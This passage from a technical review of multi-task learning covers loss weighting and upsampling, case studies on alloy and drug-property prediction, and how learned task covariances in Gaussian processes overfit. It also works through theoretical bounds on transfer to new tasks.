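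Weighting causes another problem in deep networks, which usually train on small random batches. Most batches contain no example from a very small task. When one does, the weight multiplies that example's gradient, the change it would make to the network, so the training steps are right on average but vary widely from batch to batch.

Upsampling, which draws the small task's examples more often, spreads the same influence over many steps. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) shows that its updates can have much lower variance than weighted ones. In *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), Li, Xu and colleagues compare the two methods for languages with little training data. They prove that the methods are equivalent if every step uses the full dataset, but with random batches, upsampling converges faster and is more likely to overfit. They recommend upsampling heavily at first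 and reducing it later.

A compromise is to divide each task's total loss by nₜ raised to an exponent between 0 and 1. With an exponent of one half, an example from a task with 1/65 as much data gets about 8 times the weight, instead of the 65 times it would get with an exponent of 1. *Quantum-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning with Learnable Weighting for Pharmacokinetic and Toxicity Prediction* (2025) makes the exponent learnable.

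### Metal alloys

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, studied a Korean database with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, 800 of hardness and 840 of whether an alloy forms a glass. The three properties came from largely different alloys. Kang compared separate networks for each task, a network that shared its lower layers across tasks, and a version of the shared network that also learned how strongly each task should inform the others. Kang weighted the losses by 1 for resistivity, 65 for hardness and 62 for glass formation. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

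| | Separate | Shared | Shared, with learned relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistivity, R² | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Hardness, R² | 0.832 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Glass formation, share of glass-formers found | 0.617 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Glass formation, AUC | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.912 |

Sharing made both numerical predictions worse. Kang counts glass formation as a success because the shared networks found more of the glass-forming alloys. But the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks glass-formers above other alloys, fell slightly. The shared networks probably just labelled more alloys as glass-formers, and lowering a separate network's threshold would have the same effect.

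Kang then repeated the training with fewer resistivity measurements.

| Resistivity measurements | Hardness R² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

He concludes that the imbalance is the main cause of the harm. But if he again set the weights from the sample sizes, the weight on hardness rose from about 1 to 65 over the same range, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that weight from the effect of the imbalance.

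There is good reason to suspect the weights. Kang's published loss already averages over the labelled examples in each batch, and the weight of 65 is applied in addition to that. With random batches of 32, about 38% of batches would contain a hardness measurement, usually just one. Over a training run, hardness would then have about 25 times the weight of resistivity, applied in occasional large steps. Kang blames the weights for unstable gradients and used a weight of 10 in later experiments. Both numerical predictions improved, to an R² of 0.761 for hardness and 0.874 for resistivity.

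Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Kang trained the lower layers on resistivity alone, froze them, and trained only the top layers on hardness. This gave an R² of 0.860, against 0.868 for a network trained on hardness from scratch. He takes this as evidence that resistivity does not help predict hardness. It also shows that features learned entirely from resistivity can predict hardness well, so the large task's control of the shared layers cannot explain a fall to 0.7. Most of that fall must have come from training the tasks jointly.

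The evidence that the tasks are unrelated is weaker than it looks. The learned relations were all about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the training loss included a penalty that pushed them towards zero. The gradients of different tasks were at right angles on average, but these tasks shared hardly any examples, and *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* found gradients to be an unreliable measure of how tasks are related in that case. Kang also reports angles of 66 to 75 degrees, but he calculated them from textbook formulas for how the properties depend on composition.

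With the milder weights, PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's, improved hardness predictions the most. It raised the R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855 but lowered the R² for resistivity from 0.874 to 0.852. Kang gives two baselines for a separate hardness network, 0.832 and 0.868, and PCGrad beats only the first.

### Very small molecular tasks

Some of the largest reported gains come from drug data. *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* (Adrian, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 3,521 compounds and six properties. Two of the tasks, with 120 and 135 training molecules, were to predict how much of a drug stays unbound in rat and in human blood plasma. For a network trained from scratch, training on all six tasks raised the squared correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.12 to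 0.50 for rats and from 0.19 to 0.57 for humans. The conditions were favourable because these two tasks concern the same property in two species. The test sets were also small, with around 30 molecules each if the 80-20 split between training and test data held for every property.

The gains were smaller for KERMT, a network pretrained on 11 million molecules. Its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for rats and from 0.38 to 0.48 for humans. On a different public dataset, sharing lowered some scores. One task in that dataset, with about 1,000 training molecules, was to predict how fast rat liver extracts break down a drug. The score on this task fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for the network trained from scratch and from 0.40 to 0.21 for another pretrained network, but rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for KERMT.

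Adrian and colleagues were surprised that sharing across tasks helped KERMT most on large tasks. On the drug company Merck's own data, KERMT's score for a task with 41,000 training molecules rose from 0.64 to 0.71. This seems to conflict with Ashton and Sollich's theory, which assumes that the test inputs resemble the training inputs. The Merck test set contained the newest molecules, so even a large task may have had few training examples similar to them. Other tasks can still help with such molecules, particularly since the full dataset covered about 800,000 compounds.

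In *D2ML*, Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026) looked for molecules that block a protein involved in lung cancer, a problem much like the drug company's at the start of this section. They trained on 21,228 molecules from a quick screen, 1,273 from a more careful test of unpurified samples, and 114 from an accurate test of purified ones. They compared separate networks with a shared one. For the two smaller tasks, the scores are rank correlations between predictions and measurements.

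| Test set | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Careful test, 180 molecules | 0.271 | 0.402 |
| Accurate test, 24 held-out molecules | 0.420 | 0.443 |
| Accurate test, 84 new molecules | 0.120 | 0.175 |

Only the gain on the middle task is convincing. With 24 molecules, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, far more than the difference of 0.02. A linear model trained on the 114 molecules alone shows how unreliable such small test sets are. It scored 0.624 on the 24 held-out molecules, better than either network, but −0.029 on the 84 new ones.

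Nigam and colleagues also checked how much each task influenced the shared layers. In a trial run without balancing, the quick screen accounted for 82.2% of the loss but only 14.5% of the total size of the gradients in the shared layers, so the task with the largest share of the loss doesn't necessarily have the most influence on those layers. Each task's loss was averaged over its molecules, so the 82.2% reflects the scale of the losses, not the number of molecules.

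Large improvements on tiny tasks deserve some suspicion. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) reports on a liver enzyme for which only 67 compounds counted as active. A model trained on that enzyme alone had an AUC of 0.238, one trained on pooled data from all targets had 0.428, and a multi-task network had 0.686. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a shortage of data should push a model towards that value, so a score of 0.238 suggests that the training and test compounds differed in some systematic way. The comparison also switches from a random forest to a neural network, so sharing across tasks may not account for the whole improvement.

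A broader test gives a more mixed result. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal, 2025) predicted whether compounds act on each of 244 proteins, mostly from one family, with at least 100 measurements per protein. Sharing significantly improved the AUC for 137 of the proteins, before correcting for the number of tests. GradNorm, which adjusts the task weights during training to balance the gradients, made no difference.

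They also fitted a learning curve to each task, of the form c − exp(b − an), where n is the number of examples and c is the score the task would reach with unlimited data. Tasks that gained from sharing tended to have a higher c, but the gains were not associated with a, the speed of learning. In Ashton and Sollich's theory, by contrast, sharing speeds up learning but does not change the final performance. The two results are hard to compare, since c is an extrapolation and a network of fixed size may never reach the best possible score.

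Millinghoffer and colleagues did not try to estimate a task covariance, because they consider it impossible with data this incomplete. They had 222,249 measurements for 12.3 million possible compound-protein pairs. If the measurements were spread at random, two typical proteins would share only about 16 compounds.

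## How does a learned covariance overfit the training tasks?

The limits in the previous section assume that a model knows the true correlation between tasks. In practice it has to estimate Omega from the training data, and it then treats the estimate as exact. Bonilla and colleagues first choose the Omega that maximises the marginal likelihood, then put it into the standard formulas for a Gaussian process's mean and variance. Those formulas have no term for the error in Omega, so a chance resemblance between two training tasks affects the predictions as much as a real one would, and the error bars leave out this uncertainty.

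The marginal likelihood does little to prevent this. Suppose we know 20 independent weights exactly for each of two unrelated tasks, and the estimated correlation between the tasks is 0.5. Among ten unrelated tasks, the largest correlation that arises by chance is typically about this size. If the model also fits the two variances, the data are about 18 times as probable under a correlation of 0.5 as under a correlation of zero. Even when tasks are unrelated, each free correlation in Omega raises the maximum of the log marginal likelihood by about half a unit on average in large samples, so extra entries seem to improve the fit.

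### A correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.2

In the two-school example, both numbers have variance one and the first school's number is s. Suppose the true correlation is r but the model uses an estimate q. It guesses qs for the second school, and its average squared error is

1 − 2rq + q² = (1 − r²) + (q − r)².

The first term on the right is the error that remains with the correct correlation, and the second is the error added by using the wrong one. But the model calculates a variance of 1 − q². Ignoring the first school gives an error of 1, so when r and q are both positive, sharing increases the error once q exceeds 2r. The table shows the results for r = 0.2.

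| Estimate q | Actual error | Variance the model calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 0.19 |

With q = 0.9, the actual error is more than seven times the calculated variance. A range that should contain the second school's number 95% of the time contains it only 52% of the time.

Underestimating a correlation is much safer than overestimating it. If the true correlation r is 0.9 and the estimate q is 0.2, the error is 0.68, which is far above the 0.19 that the correct value would give but still lower than the error from ignoring the first school. The calculated variance of 0.96 overstates this error. An estimate with the wrong sign always gives a larger error than ignoring the first school.

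### How slowly the error fades

Data from the second school eventually correct the mistake, but the model's false confidence slows the correction. Suppose we measure the second school's number n times, with a noise variance of 1. The model combines the average measurement with its guess from the first school, and the weight on the measurements is v/(v + 1/n), where v is the variance it calculated before seeing them. With q = 0.9, the weight after five measurements is 0.49, compared with 0.83 under the correct correlation. The model would need about 25 measurements to reach 0.83.

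| Measurements of the second school | Weight on them | Actual error | Variance the model calculates | Error if it ignored the first school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

As measurements are added, the relative harm from sharing first grows and then shrinks. With no measurements, sharing makes the error 45% higher. After five measurements, it makes the error about two and a half times as high, because a model that ignored the first school would have learned quickly from the same five.

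The table keeps q fixed at 0.9. A real model could re-estimate q, but measuring the same number repeatedly hardly helps, because it still gives only one pair of values for judging how the schools are related.

### What a single estimate leaves out

A model could instead average its predictions over all the plausible correlations. Suppose that, given the evidence, r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, and the first school is two standard deviations above the norm. The second school's number then has mean 0 and variance 1 if r is 0, and mean 1.6 and variance 0.36 if r is 0.8. Averaging over both gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.32, while a model that uses only r = 0.8 predicts a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36.

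The averaged variance is higher than the variance of 1 that we started with. It should be, because an extreme result at the first school matters a great deal under one correlation and not at all under the other. The error bars should widen as the first school's result, s, becomes more extreme, but with a single estimate of the correlation they have the same width for every s.

The size of the problem depends on how precise the estimate is. Suppose q comes from separate data, is right on average, and has standard error τ. The average error is then 1 − r² + τ², while the variance the model calculates is 1 − r² − τ² on average. Uncertainty about the correlation therefore raises the average error by τ² and lowers the average calculated variance by the same amount.

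### One hundred and thirty-nine schools

The clearest sign of this kind of overfitting in real data comes from the London schools. Bonilla and colleagues split the students at random ten times, each time training on 75% of them, or about 83 per school. They compared versions of Omega with different ranks, where the rank is the number of values that describe each school.

| How the model relates the schools | Numbers to estimate for the relations | Variance explained | Standard deviation over splits |
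|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 21.1% | 1.2 |
| Omega of rank 1 | 139 | 27.0% | 2.0 |
| Omega of rank 2 | 278 | 29.2% | 1.6 |
| Omega of rank 3 | 417 | 24.9% | 1.6 |
| Omega of rank 5 | 695 | 21.0% | 2.4 |
| Computed from school descriptors | about 8 | 31.6% | 1.6 |

The drop from rank 2 to rank 3 is more than twice the standard deviation over splits, so the choice of students is unlikely to explain it.

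A rank-5 model can represent any Omega of rank 2 by setting the extra values to zero, so its highest marginal likelihood is at least as high as the rank-2 model's. If the search came close to that maximum, the rank-5 model's worse predictions are due to overfitting. If it stopped at a lower value than the rank-2 model reached, the search failed. Comparing the marginal likelihoods on the training data would show which happened, but Bonilla and colleagues report only the test results.

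The version based on school descriptors did best. Bonilla and colleagues blame the size of a free-form Omega for the free-form versions' weaker results, but a difference in information may also have contributed. The descriptor version used facts that the free-form versions left out, such as the share of students eligible for free school meals.

Another result from Bonilla and colleagues supports their explanation better. Some descriptors changed from year to year, so they also tried treating every distinct description as its own task. This raised the number of tasks from 139 to 288 without adding any values to estimate, and the variance explained rose to 33.1%.

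A large Omega does not always lead to poor predictions. Zhang and Yeung report that MTRL, their convex method, explained 29.9% of the variance with an unrestricted Omega for all 139 schools. They chose its penalty strengths by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out training data. But MTRL also received the school descriptors as inputs, so the comparison with the free-form Gaussian process is not quite fair.

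### A robot arm with seven joints

Zhang and Yeung also tested the multi-task Gaussian process on their robot-arm data, which has 21 inputs measuring position, speed and acceleration. They drew 600 training points and 1,400 test points for each joint and repeated this ten times. The errors below are fractions of each torque's variance, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

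| Joint | Separate models | Multi-task Gaussian process (standard deviation) | MTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.287 | 0.343 (0.104) | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.789 (0.048) | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.231 | 0.556 (0.051) | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.315 (0.124) | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.010 (0.007) | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.069 (0.017) | 0.085 |
| 7 | 0.675 | 0.646 (0.472) | 0.345 |

The Gaussian process had more than three times the error of a separate model on the second joint, but it cut the error by 80% or more on the fifth and sixth.

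This looks like a severe case of negative transfer, but overfitting Omega doesn't explain it well. With seven tasks, Omega has only 28 separate entries, and the model had 4,200 measurements. MTRL estimated an Omega of the same size from the same data and did better than separate models on every joint.

Poor optimisation is more likely, given how sensitive the Gaussian process's fit is to its starting values. The seventh joint's results varied enormously between splits, which is consistent with the search ending in different places. The second joint's error was high in every split, which suggests a more systematic cause, such as a bad starting point common to all the runs or an input covariance that suited only some joints. Bonilla and colleagues' experiments also used one noise variance for all tasks, which may have suited some joints badly if Zhang and Yeung kept that setting.

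Zhang and Yeung were testing the multi-task Gaussian process as a competitor to their own method, and they do not say how many starting points they tried for it. For their separate models, they used kernel ridge regression, which makes the same kind of prediction as a Gaussian process, but they chose its settings by cross-validation instead of marginal likelihood. Some of the difference may come from that choice and not from sharing. On their product review data, however, the multi-task Gaussian process classified opinions more accurately than separate models for all four types of product and all three sizes of training set.

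A later test on the same robot arm reversed the result. In *Non-linear Multitask Learning with Deep Gaussian Processes*, Boustati, Damoulas and Savage (2019) compared separate and multi-task Gaussian processes as baselines for a new method, so they had no obvious reason to favor either. Each training point gave the torque of one randomly chosen joint. The errors are in standard deviations of the torque, averaged over joints.

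| Training points in total | Separate Gaussian processes | Multi-task Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.26 |

With 5,000 points, each joint had about 714, slightly more than in Zhang and Yeung's test. Sharing cut the error by more than half.

The benefit of sharing with 2,000 or more points is real for this setup, because the two Gaussian processes used the same optimisation algorithm at each size. In the table, sharing seems to start working somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 points, but that threshold may only reflect a change of algorithm. Boustati and colleagues trained the Gaussian processes with L-BFGS on up to 1,000 points and with Adam on more. A Bayesian neural network trained on all seven joints had an error of only 0.34 with 1,000 points, so the data already contained much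 of what the Gaussian processes had failed to learn.

### When the model cannot keep tasks apart

Some negative transfer in Gaussian processes is not caused by estimation error. *Minimizing Negative Transfer of Knowledge in Multivariate Gaussian Processes* (Kontar, Raskutti and Zhou, 2019) gives an example with two functions, 1 + sin(x) and 4 + 0.5 sin(1.5x). The researchers took 20 evenly spaced measurements of each between 0 and 10, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted the functions separately and together. The joint model was clearly worse, especially for the second function, which it made too smooth.

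Their joint model builds each function by smoothing the same hidden random function, with a different smoothing width for each task. If the widths are ν₁ and ν₂, the correlation between the two functions at the same input has size

√(2ν₁ν₂/(ν₁² + ν₂²)).

The widths therefore determine the size of the correlation. It is ±0.96 when they differ by a factor of 1.5, and still ±0.44 when they differ by a factor of ten. The model cannot represent the two tasks as unrelated, however much data it has.

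The constants 1 and 4 may have made the problem worse. The model assumes that each function averages zero, but Kontar and colleagues do not mention subtracting the averages first. Without that step, two functions that stay mostly above zero look correlated. I calculate from the formulas above that the measurements would have a correlation of about 0.86 around zero, but about −0.25 around their own averages.

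In *On Negative Transfer and Structure of Latent Functions in Multi-output Gaussian Processes*, Li and Kontar (2020) prove that, for most smoothing functions in common use, a model of this kind needs at least as many hidden functions as there are unrelated groups of tasks to set all the covariances between groups to zero. The number of groups is usually unknown beforehand, so the safe choice is one hidden function per task.

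In a test on three very different curves with 20 measurements each, the average squared error was 25.2 with one hidden function, 11.5 with two, and 0.0016 with three or four. Forcing the curves to share one function probably isn't the only cause of the 25.2 error. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 13, and the model could have come close to that by treating the curves as noise, so the search probably also stopped at a poor solution.

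Adding hidden functions lets the model separate the tasks, but it also adds parameters. In a test with 50 tasks and eight training points per task, Li and Kontar fitted 20 hidden functions, which meant estimating 2,050 parameters from 400 measurements, and predictions became much worse. They attribute this to the search for parameter values, since the likelihood has many local peaks where the model generalises badly.

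The number of parameters alone does not predict when a learned covariance will overfit. In a smaller test, Li and Kontar used eight tasks in four related pairs, with seven measurements per task. Four hidden functions were enough to keep the pairs separate. Using eight did not make predictions noticeably worse, even though it required estimating 136 parameters from 56 measurements.

### Correlations with the wrong sign

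Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation*, describe how the search for a covariance between two tasks could go wrong in the simpler model of Bonilla and colleagues. If one task has a strong signal and little noise, while the other has a weak signal and a lot of noise, the first task dominates the gradient used to adjust their covariance. Jiang and colleagues argue that this can make the covariance negative even when the tasks are positively related, and that with few or unbalanced data the search may never recover.

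With a small dataset, the likelihood can have local peaks at correlations of opposite sign. Suppose two tasks each have a known variance of 1, and we have only two independent, noise-free pairs of values, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.5). The likelihood has one peak at a correlation of 0.63 and another at −0.51, and the first is only about 1.1 times as high. A search that starts at −0.2 ends at the negative peak. The second peak appears because the values are smaller than expected for a variance of 1, and a strong correlation of either sign makes such small values more probable. With more data, the average size of the values settles near its expected level, and the extra peak disappears.

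It is less clear whether this causes much harm in practice. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with 15 measurements each of 1 + sin(0.5x) and 3 + 0.5 sin(1.5x), where the joint model misses the peak of the first function. But the second function oscillates three times as fast, and the model uses one input covariance for both, so it could miss the peak even with the right correlation between them. They don't report the covariance the model learned between the two functions.

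In the larger experiments, sharing usually helped. The 18 tasks came from six sets of three related functions, and the ordinary joint model had a lower test error than separate models on 14 of them. On the first task, a separate model had an error of 0.04 on the training data and 0.70 on the test data, compared with 0.14 and 0.21 for the joint model. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the separate model had fitted the noise. Sharing prevented this overfitting within the task, though it may have introduced errors between tasks.

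### When flexible sharing does no harm

Sharing between unrelated tasks is harmless only if the model can represent them as unrelated. A full Omega can do this with off-diagonal entries of zero, although the tasks still share one input covariance. A rank-5 Omega without extra variance on the diagonal cannot do this for 139 schools.

Kontar and colleagues propose a model for two tasks in which each task has its own hidden function and a third hidden function connects them. If the third function has zero strength, the predictions are exactly those of two separate models. Kontar and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the probability of estimating exactly zero strength for unrelated tasks approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. This guarantee is weakest when data are scarce, which is when people most want to share information between tasks.

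The estimate must also be precise enough. Given the average error of 1 − r² + τ² above, sharing helps on average only if the standard error τ is smaller than the size of the true correlation r. Weaker correlations are better ignored, even when they are real. The correlation must be at least about 0.4 in size with five independent pairs of values, 0.22 with 20 pairs, and 0.10 with 100.

A wrong correlation also matters little once a task has plenty of its own data. If every task has noise-free data at the same inputs, transfer between tasks cancels, and a wrong correlation has no effect on the predicted values. A wrong variance on Omega's diagonal would still distort the error bars.

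## Do the learned relations help on a new task?

Suppose that girls outscored boys by about the same amount at all 139 London schools. A model trained on enough students would learn this relation correctly and with high confidence. If boys were ahead at a 140th school, the relation would skew the model's predictions there, even though it was true of every training school. More examples per training task make a relation that comes from noise fade, but they increase the model's confidence in a relation that really holds among those tasks.

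A learned relation can fail on a new task because the training set contains too few tasks. For example, if each task is a school and boys are ahead at 5% of schools, a random sample of 20 schools has a 36% chance of including none of them, however many students each school has. Adding schools would fix this, but adding only London schools would not help if the new school came from a different population, such as schools in another country.

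### Adding a task to Omega

Zhang and Yeung's procedure for adding a new task enlarges Omega to a matrix with four blocks:

| | Old tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | (1 − v)Ω | ω |
| New task | ωᵀ | v |

Here v is the new task's variance, and ω contains its covariances with the old tasks. The factor 1 − v keeps the trace at 1. It rescales all the old entries equally, so the correlations between the old tasks don't change. The procedure also keeps the old tasks' weights. It chooses only ω, v and the new task's weights and intercept, by minimising the error on the new task plus MTRL's usual penalties. This avoids retraining on all the tasks, but the new data cannot correct earlier mistakes.

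Those mistakes limit what the model can learn about the new task. The enlarged matrix is a valid covariance matrix only if

ωᵀΩ⁻¹ω ≤ v − v²,

and this constraint contains the old Omega. Suppose the model has wrongly learned a correlation of 0.9 between two unrelated schools. A new school has a true correlation of 0.8 with the first and zero with the second. The constraint rules this combination out. If the model sets the correlation with the first school to 0.8, the correlation with the second must be between 0.46 and 0.98. If it sets the correlation with the second school to zero, the correlation with the first can be at most 0.44.

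Errors in the old weights carry over too, because the third term of the objective pulls the new task's weights towards a weighted sum of the old tasks' weights. The method averages the error over the new task's examples, so the balance between error and penalty stays the same as the task gets more data, unless someone lowers λ₂, for example after cross-validation.

### Starting from C

C needs no new entries for a new task, and it contains nearly all the information that the training tasks can provide about that task. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) shows that a learner that already knows the true prior gains nothing from learning several tasks together. The true C is the best choice on average for new tasks from the same population, but it can work very badly for a task that is unusual in that population or comes from outside it.

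Suppose each task has two weights with mean zero. Across the training tasks, the first weight has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01. The features are uncorrelated, and the features and the noise each have variance 1, so estimating a weight from n examples gives an error variance of about 1/n. If the prior variance of a weight is c, the data's share in the model's estimate is nc/(nc + 1), and the prior's share is the rest. For the second weight, the two shares are equal only after 100 examples, whereas with a prior variance of 0.5 they would be equal after two.

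A new task whose first weight is 0 and second weight is 1 lies entirely along the direction in which the training tasks hardly vary. The table shows the average squared error in this task's second weight.

| Examples | Error, prior variance 0.01 | Variance the model calculates | Error, prior variance 0.5 | Error, own data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.009 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
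| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

After ten examples, the actual error is about 90 times the variance the model calculates. The value 0.01 may still be exactly right for the training tasks, and unlimited data on each of those tasks would not change it.

A prior variance of 0.5 for both weights is roughly what the model would use given the total variance but not the direction. With ten examples, this prior gives a total error over both weights of 0.17 for a typical task from the training population, compared with 0.10 under the learned C. For the unusual task, the total error is also 0.17, compared with 0.91. The learned C therefore does worse on average if more than about one in twelve new tasks is of the unusual kind. If such tasks had been as common in training, C would have had a larger variance in that direction, so the problem arises only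 when the new tasks differ from the training set.

### What the theory guarantees

The basic theory of learning for new tasks assumes that these tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) calls this source an environment and describes it by a probability distribution over tasks. The learner draws T tasks from this distribution and n examples of each, then chooses a hypothesis space (a set of candidate solutions) that contains a good solution to each training task. A set of shared features is one way to define such a space.

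Baxter proves that if the number of tasks T and the number of examples per task n are both large enough, the average loss on the training tasks will be close to the expected loss on a new task of the best solution in the same space. The learner needs many tasks to learn what the environment is like, and many examples to learn what each task is like. Once it has a good space, it needs fewer examples to learn a new task because it has fewer candidate solutions to choose from.

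The numbers in the theorem are too large to use as a practical guide. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and we want the two losses to be within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability. Even for the simplest possible family of hypothesis spaces, the theorem guarantees this only with about 130,000 tasks and 6,400 examples of each. Far fewer would probably be enough.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, give a sharper bound for shared features. Leaving out constants and the complexity of the model, the extra error on a new task is at most of the order of

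1/√T + 1/√n.

The first part comes from learning the features from a limited number of tasks, and more examples per task do not reduce it. For the training tasks, the corresponding part is of the order of 1/√(nT), so extra examples do help. Maurer and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case. If every task consists of a single input and output that never change, one example reveals everything about a task and further examples add nothing. The learner then has T observations, whatever the value of n.

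Even this bound guarantees little for the London schools. One of its terms depends only on the number of tasks and the required confidence. For 139 tasks and 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.50, while the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 3,500 tasks.

### Covering the directions that a new task needs

The 1/√T term seems to conflict with common practice, since many successful models learn features from a few large tasks. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, resolve the conflict by changing the assumption. They do not require tasks to be random draws from an environment. They require the training tasks to cover the features that the new task will need. If the new task has m examples, the extra error is then at most of the order of

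(1/ν) √((h + Tf)/(nT)) + √(f/m),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here h measures the complexity of the shared features, and f measures the complexity of the part that is specific to each task. The number ν measures coverage.

In Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound, more examples per training task do help on a new task. With ten training tasks and unlimited data on each, the first term falls to zero, while Maurer and colleagues' bound would still contain 1/√10. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the training tasks cover everything new tasks need, whereas in Maurer and colleagues' setting ten random tasks might miss something.

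For models that are linear in the shared features, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aₜaₜᵀ, where aₜ contains task t's weights on the features. In the two-direction example, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, so 1/ν is about 100. If the training tasks had a variance of 0.5 in both directions, 1/ν would be about 2. The first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so making up for this 50-fold difference would take about 2,500 times as many examples per task. If the training tasks don't use a direction at all, ν is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. It is then impossible to tell from the training data which features are the true ones and which are wrong in that direction, so transfer to a task that depends on that direction is impossible.

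Tripuraneni and colleagues use the training tasks only to find the features, then fit the new task's weights on those features freely. Weak coverage, where the training tasks rarely use a direction, makes that direction hard to find. Once the model has found it, though, the new task can use it as much as any other, so weak coverage stops mattering with enough training data. A model that uses C as a prior, by contrast, keeps shrinking the new task's weight in that direction however much training data it has, because it learned from the training tasks that the weight there has low variance.

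The theorem has conditions that matter when data are scarce. All tasks must have the same distribution of inputs, and the model must be able to represent the true shared features. In the version for logistic regression with d inputs, each training task also needs at least on the order of d examples, which is roughly enough to learn the task on its own. The theorem therefore applies when only the new task has few examples, but not when every task does.

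### Where the guarantee stops

Baxter's guarantee is about the average new task, so it allows very poor performance on some tasks. He uses Markov's inequality to limit how many tasks can have a high loss. If the guaranteed average loss is 0.05, at most 10% of new tasks can have a loss of 0.5 or more. The guarantee doesn't identify those tasks beforehand. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound holds for each new task in a given class, but checking its coverage condition requires knowing the true features, or at least which directions new tasks will depend on.

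If the new tasks come from a different environment, an extra term appears. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the gap between the average loss on the training tasks and the expected loss on new ones by a sum of three parts. Two of them depend on how much the model's parameters reveal about the training data, and they shrink as the data grow if that information grows more slowly. The third is

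√(2s²D),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions and s is a measure of how much the loss can vary. The sample size does not appear in this term. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, so that s is at most ½, and 10% of the test examples are of a kind that never occurs in training, while the rest follow the training distribution. D is then 0.105 and the term is 0.23. The real gap could be at most 0.1 in this case, so the bound is loose, but more training data of the same kind would not remove it.

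Liu also considers training on a broad range of tasks when the new tasks will all come from a narrow part of that range. Adding training tasks that are only weakly related to the new ones can then make the bound worse. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a worse bound doesn't prove that the actual error would rise.

### Similar tasks or varied tasks?

Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) found in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* that similarity between the training and test tasks mattered more than the diversity of the training tasks. They trained models to recognise whether a five-second ground-motion recording contains an earthquake. They built 243 tasks by simulating earthquakes with three settings for each of five factors, such as the type of source. Each task had 420 recordings, half with a weak simulated signal hidden in real noise and half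 with only noise.

To measure how similar two tasks were, they trained a separate network on each and compared how the networks represented the data. They clustered the tasks by this measure, set aside a group of 102 for testing, and used the other 141 for training and validation. A second test set had 35 tasks made from real earthquakes. The meta-learning methods they tested, Reptile and first-order MAML, learn starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task.

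Myren and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing training tasks. One gave every task the same chance of being chosen, and the other gave every branch of the cluster tree the same chance, so the model saw a more varied mixture with fewer near-duplicates. The varied mixture made performance worse on the simulated test tasks but better on the real earthquakes. In both cases, the model performed better with the mixture that was, on average, more similar to the test tasks.

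This shows that a more varied mixture does not always help, but two mixtures and two test sets are weak evidence for a general rule. Myren and colleagues did not vary the number of training tasks. By their measure, the real and simulated earthquakes were moderately similar, yet the models adapted much more slowly to the real ones, so the measure left out something important.

The same experiments suggest that more data per training task may not help on tasks from a different source. On the real earthquakes, meta-learning beat networks trained from scratch on each new task when the training tasks were small and the new task had at least five examples per class for adaptation. With large training tasks, the networks trained from scratch did better. Myren and colleagues suggest that extra training data had left the models "dug-in", so that they needed more examples to adapt to very different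 tasks. Another possible explanation is that the networks trained from scratch also had more data in those comparisons. On the simulated test tasks, meta-learning usually still did better.

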